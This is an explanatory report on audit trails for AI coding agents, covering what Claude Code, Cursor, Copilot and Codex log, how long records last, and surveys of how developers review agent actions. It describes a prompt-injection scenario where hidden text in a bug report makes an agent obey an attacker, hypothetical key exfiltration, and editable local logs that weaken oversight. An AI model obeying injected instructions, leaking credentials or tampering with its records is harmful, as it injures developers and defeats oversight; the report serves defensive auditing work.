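# Audit trails for AI coding agents: what is logged, what developers review, and why the record matters

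## What a coding agent does and what records it leaves

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step software tasks for a developer. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Their use has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026, in which 59% did.

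Coding agents read files, run commands and contact outside services with the developer's access. Many of these actions leave no trace in the finished code, so anyone who later needs to know what an agent did must rely on other records. An audit trail is a record that is complete, attributable, protected and long-lived enough for someone else to establish what happened. Agents often do keep logs, contrary to a common complaint, but the log is stored on a single laptop, disappears too soon, can be edited, or nobody reads it.

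### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a request for one action such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This continues until the model replies without a tool call. One request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

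A short example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the session runs as follows:

1. The model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output: three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of its test file. The harness supplies both.
3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts`, then a second run of the tests. All three now pass.
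4. The model replies with text alone, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", and the loop ends.

That makes five tool calls: two test runs, two file reads and one edit. The developer receives a one-line message and a changed file.

The model needs the earlier calls and results to choose each next step in the loop, so some log of the agent's actions exists at least while the session lasts. In Bolin's worked example, the entry for a call holds the tool's name, the exact command (`cat README.md`, which prints a file), the folder and an identifier. The entry for the output carries the same identifier, so a reader can match the two. In long sessions, the harness saves space through compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version that the model works from afterwards.

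Developers can extend the basic set of tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside services, such as databases and browsers, through programs called MCP servers. Agent skills are reusable sets of instructions that the agent loads when a task needs them. An agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the subagent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and only a summary comes back.

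The main check on a coding agent's actions is the permission prompt, a request for the developer to approve an action before it runs. Developers can switch prompts off for some or all actions. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, without asking the developer.

### How credentials come within reach

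A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. Developers keep many of them where their everyday command-line tools can read them. Some are in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program when it starts. Others are in configuration files, such as the `.env` file in a project folder or the file that holds a login for Amazon's cloud. Private keys for connecting to other machines have their own folder. Some command-line tools also store their own logins. GitHub's `gh` tool, for instance, can keep its token in a file under the developer's home folder, and an agent that runs `gh` can act on GitHub as the developer without opening that file itself.

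The agent inherits this access because it runs under the developer's account. As Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Claude Code's file tools need permission to go outside the project folder, but a `.env` file is usually inside it. Listing the file in `.gitignore` does not stop the agent from reading it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, points out that this list affects only the version-control program git, while agents read files directly from the disk.

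A sandbox, which is a boundary the operating system enforces around running commands, can limit what an agent can access. In Claude Code it is off by default. Even when it is on, according to Anthropic, a command can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless someone lists the files to block. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns users that the tool can reach authentication keys by default. Defaults differ between products. For example, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a filter in Codex that withholds environment variables from the commands Codex starts if their names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.

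Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the resulting code. Suppose that in the example above the agent had also read a key by printing the `.env` file to check whether a missing setting was causing the failures. The edit to `auth.ts` would be identical, and the closing message might be too. A further command that posted the file's contents to a web address would not change the code either.

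When an agent reads a file, the harness adds the contents to the conversation, which is sent to the company that runs the model. Codex resends the history with each new request, so a key read in an early step can leave the machine many times. The developer has usually accepted this by choosing the product. Exfiltration is copying data to a place its owner did not authorise. It can happen through prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content the agent reads. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker opens an issue (a bug report) containing hidden instructions. When a developer asks the agent to fix the issue, the agent reads the text and also follows the attacker's instructions.

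### The kinds of record

A session can leave several records, and they differ in authorship and in audience.

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it holds | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | Version-control software, by comparing files | The lines of code that changed | The developer and code reviewers |
| Closing summary | The model | The agent's account of what it did | The developer, at the end of the task |
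| Action log | The harness | The tool calls, in order | Few people, unless they go looking |
| Transcript | The harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | The developer, on opening the file or resuming the session |
| Telemetry | The harness, which sends it to a collecting server | Selected events and measurements | Administrators or security staff, where the company has set up a server |
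| Audit trail | The organisation, from the records above and the logs of other systems | Enough to establish what happened | Investigators and auditors |

Who wrote each record matters most when the agent's summary and the log disagree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, observe that the harness records tool calls as they happen, while the agent that did the work writes the closing summary. An investigator can therefore check the summary against the log. However, the log holds the command that the model requested, and a command can do more than its name suggests. An entry for `npm test` looks the same whether the project's test script only runs tests or also opens a key file.

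The action log is often part of the transcript rather than a separate file. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine, mainly so that the developer can resume or rewind a session. Products show people the diff and the closing summary in the normal course of work, but people have to look for the stored transcript themselves.

Telemetry is more selective. Codex can produce an event for each decision on a tool call, showing whether the call was approved or denied and whether a person or a setting decided. It can produce another for each result, with the duration, whether the call succeeded, and a snippet of the output. As of May 2026, Codex does not export these events by default. It does send OpenAI a small amount of anonymous usage data unless the user disables it, but this data includes the tool's name and not the command, so it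 is of little use for reconstructing a session.

An audit trail has to meet a higher standard than a log. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also contain enough information for someone to reconstruct and examine events. A folder of transcripts may or may not meet that standard.

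### Five tests of an audit trail

Established security controls give a basis for judging these records, although the controls were written for computer systems in general. CSF Tools' *03.03* reproduces one set of NIST's audit controls, and the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) applies a closely related set to one federal agency. Applied to coding agents, these controls yield five tests: completeness, attribution, protection from alteration, retention and legibility.

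A complete audit trail covers all the relevant events and records enough detail about each one. Both texts require each entry to show the type of event, its time, location, source and outcome, and who or what was involved. For a coding agent, the events should include file reads, refused actions, calls to MCP servers and the work of subagents. OWASP recommends an audit trail that shows which developer approved which AI-generated change, with the tool and model version. That helps in tracing a bug, but it would miss the printed `.env` file because nothing changed. For agents that run on build servers, OWASP recommends logging all actions. Gaps in the record also have to be noticeable. The Department of Education requires an alert within minutes when logging fails. Without one, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent was inactive or its records were lost.

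Attribution means tying an action to the session that performed it and to the person who authorised it. This is hard when an agent uses the developer's credentials, because the service it connects to may record only the developer's name, whether the developer or the agent acted. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked for comments on topics including auditing and non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot plausibly deny an action afterwards. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing an action to the agent's own identity, and from there to the human who delegated the authority.

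An audit record is weak evidence if the person or agent it describes can change it. NIST's controls call for protecting audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and for letting only a few privileged users manage logging. A plain text transcript in the developer's home folder does not normally meet these requirements. The developer can edit it, and so can any command the agent runs under the developer's account, unless a sandbox prevents it. The Department of Education sends its logs to a central store, so there is a copy that cannot be changed from the machine under investigation.

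Retention, the length of time a record is kept before deletion, has to exceed the delay between a theft and its discovery, which nobody knows in advance. Longer retention also increases the risk of exposing secrets, because a complete transcript of a session in which the agent read a key contains the key. Redaction, the removal or masking of sensitive content, reduces that risk, but careless redaction can also remove the evidence of which key the agent read. Some customers arrange for the model provider to keep none of their data, which protects confidentiality but leaves investigators no second copy of the session to request from the provider.

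Finally, someone who was not present must be able to read the record. NIST's controls include condensing audit records into reports for after-the-fact investigations without altering the original content or time order. A log of hundreds of tool calls with their raw output may be complete but still too long for a reader to find one command in an afternoon.

### Five questions after a suspected key theft

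Suppose a company discovers a stranger using a cloud key from a developer's laptop, where a coding agent had also been running. The investigator has five questions to answer.

1. *Did the agent read the key?* A logged read of the file, or command output that contains the key, answers yes. The absence of both does not prove the opposite, since a program can receive a key through an environment variable or open the file by itself.
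2. *Which session read it?* A developer may run several sessions at once, each with subagents, so the entry needs a session identifier and a reliable time.
3. *Where did the key go?* If its value entered the conversation, the model provider received it, and a stored transcript may hold a copy. Beyond that, the log may show a command or an MCP call that carried the key elsewhere. A connection that a script opened will appear only in network records, if the company keeps them.
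4. *Who authorised the action?* The developer may have approved it at a permission prompt, a standing rule may have let it through, or an automatic reviewer may have passed it. A successful tool call in the log is consistent with all of these, so the record has to include the decision itself.
5. *What else was reachable?* OWASP equates the potential damage from a compromised agent with that from a compromised developer workstation. A list of what the agent touched cannot settle this question. The investigator needs the permission and sandbox settings in force at the time, which Codex attaches to its telemetry events, and an inventory of the credentials on the machine. Without these, the prudent course is to replace every credential that the developer's account could open.

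## What Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex record

Vendors use "audit log" to mean either a log of account administration (who signed in, created an API key or changed a setting) or a log of agent actions (which files the agent read and which commands it ran). After a key theft, only a log of agent actions can show that an agent read the key.

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic opened its Compliance API to users of the Claude Platform, its service for developers. The API lets a customer's own software fetch records. According to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026), the activity feed covers logins, new API keys, workspace changes and file downloads, but not interactions with the model. An administrator could see in the feed that a developer had created an API key, but not the commands that Claude Code ran with it. Anthropic added session transcripts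 to the Compliance API in August 2026, for a different group of customers.

The Claude Code settings below were in force in late 2026. For the other three products, the text gives a date with each setting.

### Claude Code: the transcript on the laptop

Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text under `~/.claude/projects/`. Each project has its own subfolder, with one file per session and one structured record per line. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not encrypt the files, so only the operating system's file permissions protect them.

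Claude (2026) describes these records field by field. Anthropic's model wrote the description in February at a blogger's request, using 825 session files from one user. Every record includes its type, the session's identifier, a UTC timestamp and its own identifier. Most also include the previous record's identifier. A reply from the model is a list of blocks, which can be text, reasoning or tool calls. Other records hold metadata such as tool approvals and timing.

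Each record points to its predecessor, so an investigator can detect a deleted line from the break in the chain. A changed line is harder to spot because none of the fields that Claude lists is a checksum or a signature. Someone could replace a command with a harmless one and leave no mark in the file. Anthropic also treats the format as internal and warns that any release can break scripts that read the files directly.

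Long sessions are harder to follow. When a conversation nears the model's limit (about 167,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes), Claude Code compacts it and writes a marker and a summary into the file. The original messages stay above the marker. One session in the 825 files ran for 21 hours and had five markers.

The conversation sometimes continues in a new file instead, as it did in 62 of the 825. No field names the earlier session, so a reader has to notice that the session identifier in the first records differs from the one in the file's name. An investigator who opens only the newest file can miss the hours in which the agent read the key. Reopening the session in Claude Code does not help much, because it loads the last summary and not the messages that the summary replaced.

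For easier review, developers can use `/export` to save the current conversation as readable text, with tool outputs, or choose an earlier session to resume from a menu. The menu leaves out sessions that a script started with `claude -p` or through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents into other programs. Anthropic says developers need the session identifier to reopen one of those, which makes automated runs, which nobody watched at the time, the hardest to find later.

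### How long the transcript lasts

Claude Code deletes transcripts once they are more than 30 days old. If an agent reads a key on March 1 and the company doesn't notice the theft until April 15, the transcript will normally be gone by then.

Claude Code may keep transcripts past the retention period, so an investigator should look for old ones before assuming that they are lost. It deletes files in the background during a session, so old files stay on a laptop where nobody starts the program. It pauses the deletion if it cannot read a settings file, because it then cannot determine which period applies. Since version 2.1.248, it also keeps sessions of any age that the developer started or last continued in the Claude desktop app, unless someone sets a limit.

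Developers can also shorten or end the record themselves by reducing the retention period to one day, setting an environment variable that stops Claude Code from writing transcripts, or deleting a project's transcripts with `claude purge`. Anthropic sensibly suggests the first two to limit the exposure of credentials, but all three leave less evidence. The only one of its suggestions that avoids this is to deny the agent access to credential files.

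### Claude Code: the telemetry export

A company that wants a copy of the record outside the developer's laptop can export Claude Code's events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes these events as the audit data source for Claude Code activity. The export is off until someone enables it and names a server. The data go to the company's own server, not to Anthropic, so the company decides how long to keep them.

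Claude Code then sends an event when the developer submits a prompt, when the model replies, when a tool call is approved or rejected, whether by a person or automatically, and when a tool finishes. Other events cover logins, changes of permission mode, connections to MCP servers, compaction and the end of a subagent's work. Events include a session identifier, and those triggered by a prompt also include an identifier for that prompt. A security team can use the prompt identifier to find, in one search, every event that followed from a prompt such as "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

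By default, however, the events omit the text of prompts and replies and the arguments of tool calls, which include commands and file paths. Tools from MCP servers that the developer added appear under the generic label `mcp_tool`. If the agent prints a `.env` file, the default event shows that the command-line tool ran, whether it succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes it returned.

With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` enabled, the event includes the full command, such as `cat .env`, which shows whether the agent printed the file. The event still omits the output, which helps here because the key in the file does not reach the collecting server. A key in the command itself does reach the server, so Anthropic advises companies to filter such values on arrival. Two other settings add tool output or the complete exchange with the model, cut off at 60 KB unless the company raises the limit or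 has the exchanges written to disk.

The event for a permission decision records the source of the decision, but not always precisely enough to show who authorised the action. If the developer clicked "Yes", the event shows a user's choice. If no prompt appeared, the source is `config`, which covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the current permission mode and approvals given earlier in the session. An investigator would have to work out which of these applied from the preceding events and from the settings files, if those have not changed since.

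Whether Claude Code's events identify the developer depends on how the developer signed in. With a Claude account, each event carries the developer's email address. Claude Code does not act under its own identity, so Anthropic attributes its commands and edits to the developer who started the session. With a plain API key, or with a model that runs through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the events normally carry only a session identifier and a random installation identifier, so the developer's company has to add the developer's name itself. The installation identifier changes if someone deletes the file that holds it.

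Administrators can impose the export through managed settings, which take precedence over a developer's own. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could redirect part of the data to another server. Current versions remove these redirects at startup. A developer can still turn the events off, unless the administrator has also locked the setting that selects the exporter.

Two details help explain gaps in the record. Since version 2.1.227, Claude Code sends an event each time it cleans up old files, with the number of transcripts deleted, so a company can tell routine deletion from a missing file that needs an explanation. Events are also numbered in order. Anthropic provides the numbers for sorting, but one missing from the middle of a sequence would point to a lost event. A company could not tell from the numbers that the export had stopped altogether.

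### Claude Code: the Compliance API

The Compliance API gives administrators session contents without requiring them to run their own server. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this coverage in August 2026 as a beta for customers of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. Administrators receive each session's prompts, replies and tool activity as a single record, with the user's verified identity.

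Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company records each request when it reaches its servers and rebuilds the session from those requests, without installing anything on the laptop. The requests include tool results, so the record contains the text of those results too. Deleting the local transcript does not delete this copy, and administrators cannot delete it through the interface either.

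The method also limits the record to, in Anthropic's words, "what Claude was asked to do and what it returned", so it doesn't show what happened on the device. Like the local log, it misses anything a script behind `npm test` does without printing it. A tool result reaches Anthropic only with the harness's next request, so if the developer closed the session right after a command ran, the record would contain the command but not its output.

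Other omissions are by design. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, the harness's standing instructions, images, and the configuration of MCP servers. It does not identify the computer or the project folder, although the OpenTelemetry events can, and its message format has no field for who approved a tool call. It also cuts each tool input and each text entry in a result to 10,000 bytes, unless the administrator's software requests more. A flag shows when text is missing, but a reviewer who keeps the default could miss a key near the end of a long output.

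The record excludes sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console, sessions through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's own cloud, sessions under a zero-data-retention agreement, and any session from before the customer enabled the feature. If a developer switches from the company login to an API key, the sessions that use the key are therefore missing. When an investigator requests a session by its identifier, the interface gives the same "not found" answer whether the session never existed, has expired, was excluded by the zero-data-retention agreement, or is inaccessible to the investigator's key.

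Each request repeats the earlier messages, so a laptop that has been tampered with could send an altered history. Anthropic compares the replies in that history with those it captured itself and labels any that do not match as unverified.

The retention period is far longer than on the laptop. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for sessions on users' machines, unless the organisation has set its own period. For organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data, the period is 30 days. Lengthening the period later does not restore messages that have already expired. The activity feed also keeps its entries for six years, so on Claude Enterprise the logs of administration and agent actions can cover the same span.

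Anthropic does not mask credentials in these transcripts and tells customers to treat them as sensitive. Keys in stored transcripts were the central problem in the Cursor breach of November 2026.

The table follows one action, an agent printing a `.env` file, through the records that Claude Code can leave.

| Record | What remains of `cat .env` | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Local transcript | The command and its output, including the key | 30 days by default |
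| OpenTelemetry, default content | The tool's name, success, duration and size of the output | As long as the company chooses |
| OpenTelemetry with tool details | The same, plus the full command | As long as the company chooses |
| Compliance API | The command and its output, including the key | Six years by default |

The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) argues that Anthropic's own controls gave security teams limited visibility before August 2026, and that the new interface still misses local configuration and the activity of other companies' models. The article promotes Token Security, which sells such monitoring, but Anthropic's own list of omissions supports the point about configuration. The article also cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Token Security, in which 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, but 82% had discovered an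 agent in the past year that they had not known about. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the contrast between the two answers suggests that many companies overestimate what they can see.

Developers on individual plans have no access to the Compliance API. Anthropic keeps copies of their sessions for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows the company to train models on the data, according to its *Data usage*. Anthropic holds these copies for its own purposes, and the developer's own record is still the local file.

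### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also keeps its session history on the developer's machine. Much of the public detail comes from users and from replies on the company's forum. According to Cursor's documentation, as quoted by a forum user named Erick, chat history is stored in a local SQLite database, which is a single file. *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* (2026), a personal write-up from April, found two such databases, one tracking the code that the AI wrote and the other holding the chats. The author found no explicit record of whether the developer had accepted or rejected the agent's suggestions.

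Newer versions also write transcripts as text files in an `agent-transcripts` folder. In the forum thread *Chat history gone after PC restart*, a user of version 2.5.25, from February 2026, had lost the chat history after a reboot. The reply called this a known issue and added, "There is no server copy." A disk failure or faulty update can therefore destroy the only record of an ordinary session on a laptop.

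In *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor*, one user reports that the transcripts contain the inputs of tool calls but not their outputs, and that some passages read `[REDACTED]`. An investigator could see from such a file that the agent ran `cat .env`, but not whether the command returned a key. Other versions of Cursor may behave differently.

The developer sees more in the chat panel, where they can unfold each command and its output. They can also export the chat to Markdown, a simple text format, as *Using chathistory on ssh sessions* describes, but the export is not always complete. According to the bug report *Transcripts no longer exported in full*, the exported file omitted the agent's commands and their output, while the panel still displayed them, so a security team that received only the file would have lacked this record.

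Cursor's background agents work on remote machines. Their conversations are stored in a remote database, according to *How to View Your Cursor Conversation History*, an undated guide. Administrators on the Enterprise plan have had an audit log since late 2025. This administrative log covers sign-ins, membership and settings, but not the commands an agent runs on a laptop. A company that wants those commands in one place has to collect them itself, with either a third-party recorder or scripts that Cursor runs at set points in a session.

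### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot includes several agents, and the record depends on where each one runs. In an editor such as Visual Studio Code, or in the command-line version, Copilot runs on the developer's machine and keeps its history there. In early 2026, Visual Studio Code could export a chat as a structured file, and the command-line version stored its sessions in the `~/.copilot` folder.

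When a developer assigns a task to Copilot's cloud agent, the agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers and delivers a pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. GitHub keeps a session log of the agent's steps and tool calls, and people with access to the repository can open it. The agent's commits name Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also linked to the session log, so a reviewer who wonders why a line changed can look up how the agent arrived at it.

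GitHub provides administrators with an audit log that keeps most events for 180 days. In early 2026, the log showed changes to Copilot licences and policies and marked actions that the cloud agent took on GitHub. According to GitHub's documentation, it did not include prompts that developers sent from their own machines, and the documentation referred companies that wanted this data to custom solutions. A company on Copilot Business could therefore use the log to find out who had switched the agent on five months earlier, but not what a local session had read.

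### Codex

OpenAI's Codex stores local sessions in dated folders under `~/.codex/sessions`, again as text files with one record per line. In early 2026, these files did not expire automatically, and a developer could reopen an old session from the command line. This suits an investigator better than Claude Code's 30-day retention, but it also leaves any keys printed during a session on the disk indefinitely.

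Like the Claude Code export, Codex's telemetry is off by default. When turned on, it includes a snippet of each tool's output, which can show that a command printed a key but can also copy the key to the collecting server. Claude Code reports only the output's size unless the company asks for more. Both products leave out the text of the developer's prompts by default.

OpenAI also has a Compliance API, for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. In early 2026, it exported prompts, replies and user identities for Codex sessions in which the developer had signed in through ChatGPT. It left out sessions that used an API key, as Anthropic's interface does. OpenAI kept the records for up to 30 days, so customers who wanted a longer history had to copy them to their own storage. For API customers, OpenAI offers a separate audit log of administrative events, such as logins and the creation of keys.

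### Seven tools tested in November 2025

Vendors' documentation describes what a product should record. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) looked for the actual logs in seven tools that can connect to MCP servers, in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* They mainly studied whether a malicious server could mislead the agent, and audit logging was one of six security features they rated. They ran several tool operations in each product, looked for log files, and checked whether the files contained parameters, times and results and whether users could access them.

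| Tool | Version tested | Audit logging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 0.14.4 | Partial |
| Claude Code | 2.0.25 | Unknown |
| Cursor | 1.6.45 | No |
| Cline | 3.34.0 | Yes |
| Continue | 1.2.10 | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | 0.9.0 | Unknown |
| Langflow | 1.7 | No |

Only Cline, an open-source extension for Visual Studio Code, received a full "Yes". Some tools with other ratings also kept records. "Unknown" means that the researchers could not settle the matter from their tests or the documentation. Claude Code already wrote transcripts to the developer's home folder at the time. "No" means either that a tool kept no log or that users could not access its log for security monitoring. Cursor kept its chats in a local database, which a security team could hardly use.

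The paper also makes a broader criticism in its text than its ratings support. It says the tested clients commonly fail to log tool calls for security review, although it rated Cline's logging as comprehensive. The ratings are the better guide because they rest on stated criteria. They are still three researchers' judgement of one version of each product, and the researchers name author bias as a possible problem.

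Huang and colleagues did not test Codex or Copilot. Codex was not available when the project began and then had weak support for MCP. They expected Copilot to resemble Cline and Continue, but those two received different ratings for audit logging ("Yes" for Cline and "Partial" for Continue), so Copilot's rating cannot be clearly inferred from theirs.

The products have changed a good deal since then. Claude Code has moved from version 2.0.25 past 2.1.280. In that time Anthropic has protected the export against redirection, added the event for deleted transcripts and opened session transcripts to Enterprise administrators, so "Unknown" no longer describes Claude Code. Cursor had reached version 2.5 by February 2026 and writes transcript files that users can open, so "No" would be too harsh today. Based on reports from its forum, "Partial" would be more accurate.

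### The four products against the five tests

The table describes the products as their makers deliver them and adds what a business customer can obtain.

| Test | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Calls and results in the local file; Enterprise copy omits API-key and cloud sessions | Calls in the local file; users report missing outputs | Steps and calls for the cloud agent; local prompts absent from the audit log | Calls and results in the local file; business export omits API-key sessions |
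| Attribution | Developer's account in exported events; automatic approvals share one label | No central record for local sessions | Cloud commits name both agent and developer | Events show whether a person or a setting approved; business export names the user |
| Protection | Local file open to editing; Enterprise copy out of the developer's reach | Local file open to editing, with no server copy | Cloud log held by GitHub; local history open to editing | Local file open to editing; business copy held by OpenAI |
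| Retention | 30 days locally; six years on Enterprise | No fixed period; users report losses | 180 days for the audit log | No expiry locally; up to 30 days in the business export |
| Legibility | Readable export; raw file splits long sessions | Readable chat panel; export may omit commands | Session log linked from the commit | Session can be reopened; raw file otherwise |

Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex all record their sessions automatically, and the Claude Code and Codex records include the commands and their output. But for a session on a developer's laptop, none of the four passes all five tests for an audit trail with its default settings. They usually fail the protection test, because the only copy of the record is an editable file on the laptop.

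The audit trail depends heavily on where the agent runs, and running it in the cloud does not always produce a better one. Copilot's cloud agent stores its log on GitHub and links it to the code. Claude Code's cloud sessions are also recorded outside the laptop, but Anthropic's Compliance API does not return them, and according to Anthropic, a user can permanently delete them at any time.

Claude Enterprise, a paid plan, comes closest to an audit trail when the Compliance API is enabled and OpenTelemetry is set to include tool details. The API supplies the contents for six years, and OpenTelemetry records the permission decisions and the device. Neither source shows what a script did after the agent started it, and the record of an automatic approval does not identify the rule that allowed it. An administrator must also have turned on both sources before the incident.

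If a theft is discovered 45 days after an agent read the key, the records still available depend on the tool. On a laptop with Claude Code's default settings, the transcript is probably gone, but an Enterprise customer with the Compliance API can still retrieve the session. A Codex user may still have the local file, but OpenAI's business copy has expired. For a local Copilot session, GitHub's audit log still covers that date but doesn't include what the agent read. With Cursor, there is a record only if the file on that laptop still exists.

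## What developers check: a survey of 203 and studies of their practice

A transcript on a laptop is useful only if someone reads it, and most developers who use coding agents concentrate on the finished code. The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who asked each developer both how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how closely they looked at its actions before approving them.

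### Who answered the survey

Wu and colleagues recruited current users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September 2026. They started with social media posts, mainly on LinkedIn, and referrals. Because these reached mostly North Americans, the researchers then recruited people elsewhere through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each person in either group could receive six dollars for a valid response.

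Paid online surveys attract careless and automated answers, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions. They first removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed an attention check or had another clear fault. In five of these, the respondent identified as a bot or language model. Among the remaining responses from social media and referrals, completion times fell into a fast group and a slow group, so they dropped the 251 that took less than 13 minutes. They then read 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". That left 203 people, 124 from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific.

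The time limit affected only the first group, where it probably removed some quick but honest answers. But the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the limit is unlikely to have produced them.

Half of the 203 respondents used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. About half worked with sensitive data. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, so the percentages give only a rough idea of developers in general.

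The questionnaire took 20 to 30 minutes and covered delegation, monitoring, code review, risk and the experience of working with agents. Respondents described their habits over the past month. They rated how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. These included reading secrets or other sensitive files, running destructive or privileged commands, changing production settings, and using the internet or outside tools.

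### Careful code review and careless approval

Only 41 of the 203 respondents (20%) said they logged or audited agent actions. This figure reflects deliberate practice, but about 160 respondents used Claude Code, which writes transcripts by default. Even if all 41 were among them, roughly 120 people who didn't report logging or auditing would normally have had transcripts on their own machines.

More respondents relied on the permission prompt, with 63% requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. An agent that leaks a key has to read the key and then send it somewhere, which involves both types of action.

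The 64% includes developers who approve web searches without close review but check everything else, which may be sensible. Wu and colleagues therefore treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake. They also did not ask about allowlists, settings that approve certain actions in advance. A developer who has allowed all file reads never sees a prompt for one, so the survey may miss some of the least supervised actions.

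Of the 202 people who answered a question about reviewing code, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

The difference of six percentage points was not statistically significant. If the two groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. The survey does not prove that the groups are the same, either. The odds ratio for approving without close review was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful reviewers could have less than half the odds of the others, or odds about 40% higher.

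It is safer to conclude only that careful code review does not guarantee careful approval, because most of the careful reviewers in this sample also let some actions through. A company whose developers review code well should not assume that they read permission prompts equally well.

Respondents who inspected diffs, however, were more careful about approving four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve an action. Another possibility is that cautious people do both.

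Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not check more. The researchers compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how they approved the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Autonomy had no significant association with any safeguard. Developers who delegate the most may therefore give permission prompts the least attention.

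### Awareness of incidents

Respondents who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to skip close review. Almost three-quarters knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 70% of this group often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The survey does not show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and for how they were recruited, the odds ratio fell only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.76. But they surveyed everyone once, so they cannot tell whether the awareness or the habit came first, and they did not measure other possible causes such as workload. The group that knew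 of no incidents was also small (46 people).

Another explanation from the researchers is that developers who know the risks may stop relying on prompts and watch the agent instead. In the whole sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Either way, the survey gives a company little reason to expect that developers will read prompts just because they have been told about past thefts.

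### Do developers watch the agent at work?

Studies that looked more closely at how developers monitor agents seem to contradict each other. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for the agent, drafted plans with it and reviewed the result. They rarely followed the action log or the model's reasoning while the agent worked, and when they did, they skimmed.

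Several of them also relied on the agent's plan when they reviewed its work, assuming the agent had followed it. One developer, who read the plan and objected to anything wrong in it, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan saves time, but it doesn't show whether the agent took extra steps. For example, a plan to fix the tests in `auth.ts` might be to run them, find the fault and correct it. An agent could do all of that and also print the `.env` file.

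Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, found that developers watched the agent much more often. In early 2025 they observed 19 developers, also at Microsoft, using Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects the developers had worked on before. The developers sent 269 prompts and followed the agent's work live for 84% of them. Once the agent had finished, they reviewed its searches and file reads after only 7% of responses, but inspected the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code.

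Kumar and colleagues think the developers rarely went back because watching live had told them enough about what the agent read. That may be true for fixing a bug. But when a key is stolen, the searches and file reads are the most important part of the session, and a developer who missed them live would almost never have gone back to look at them.

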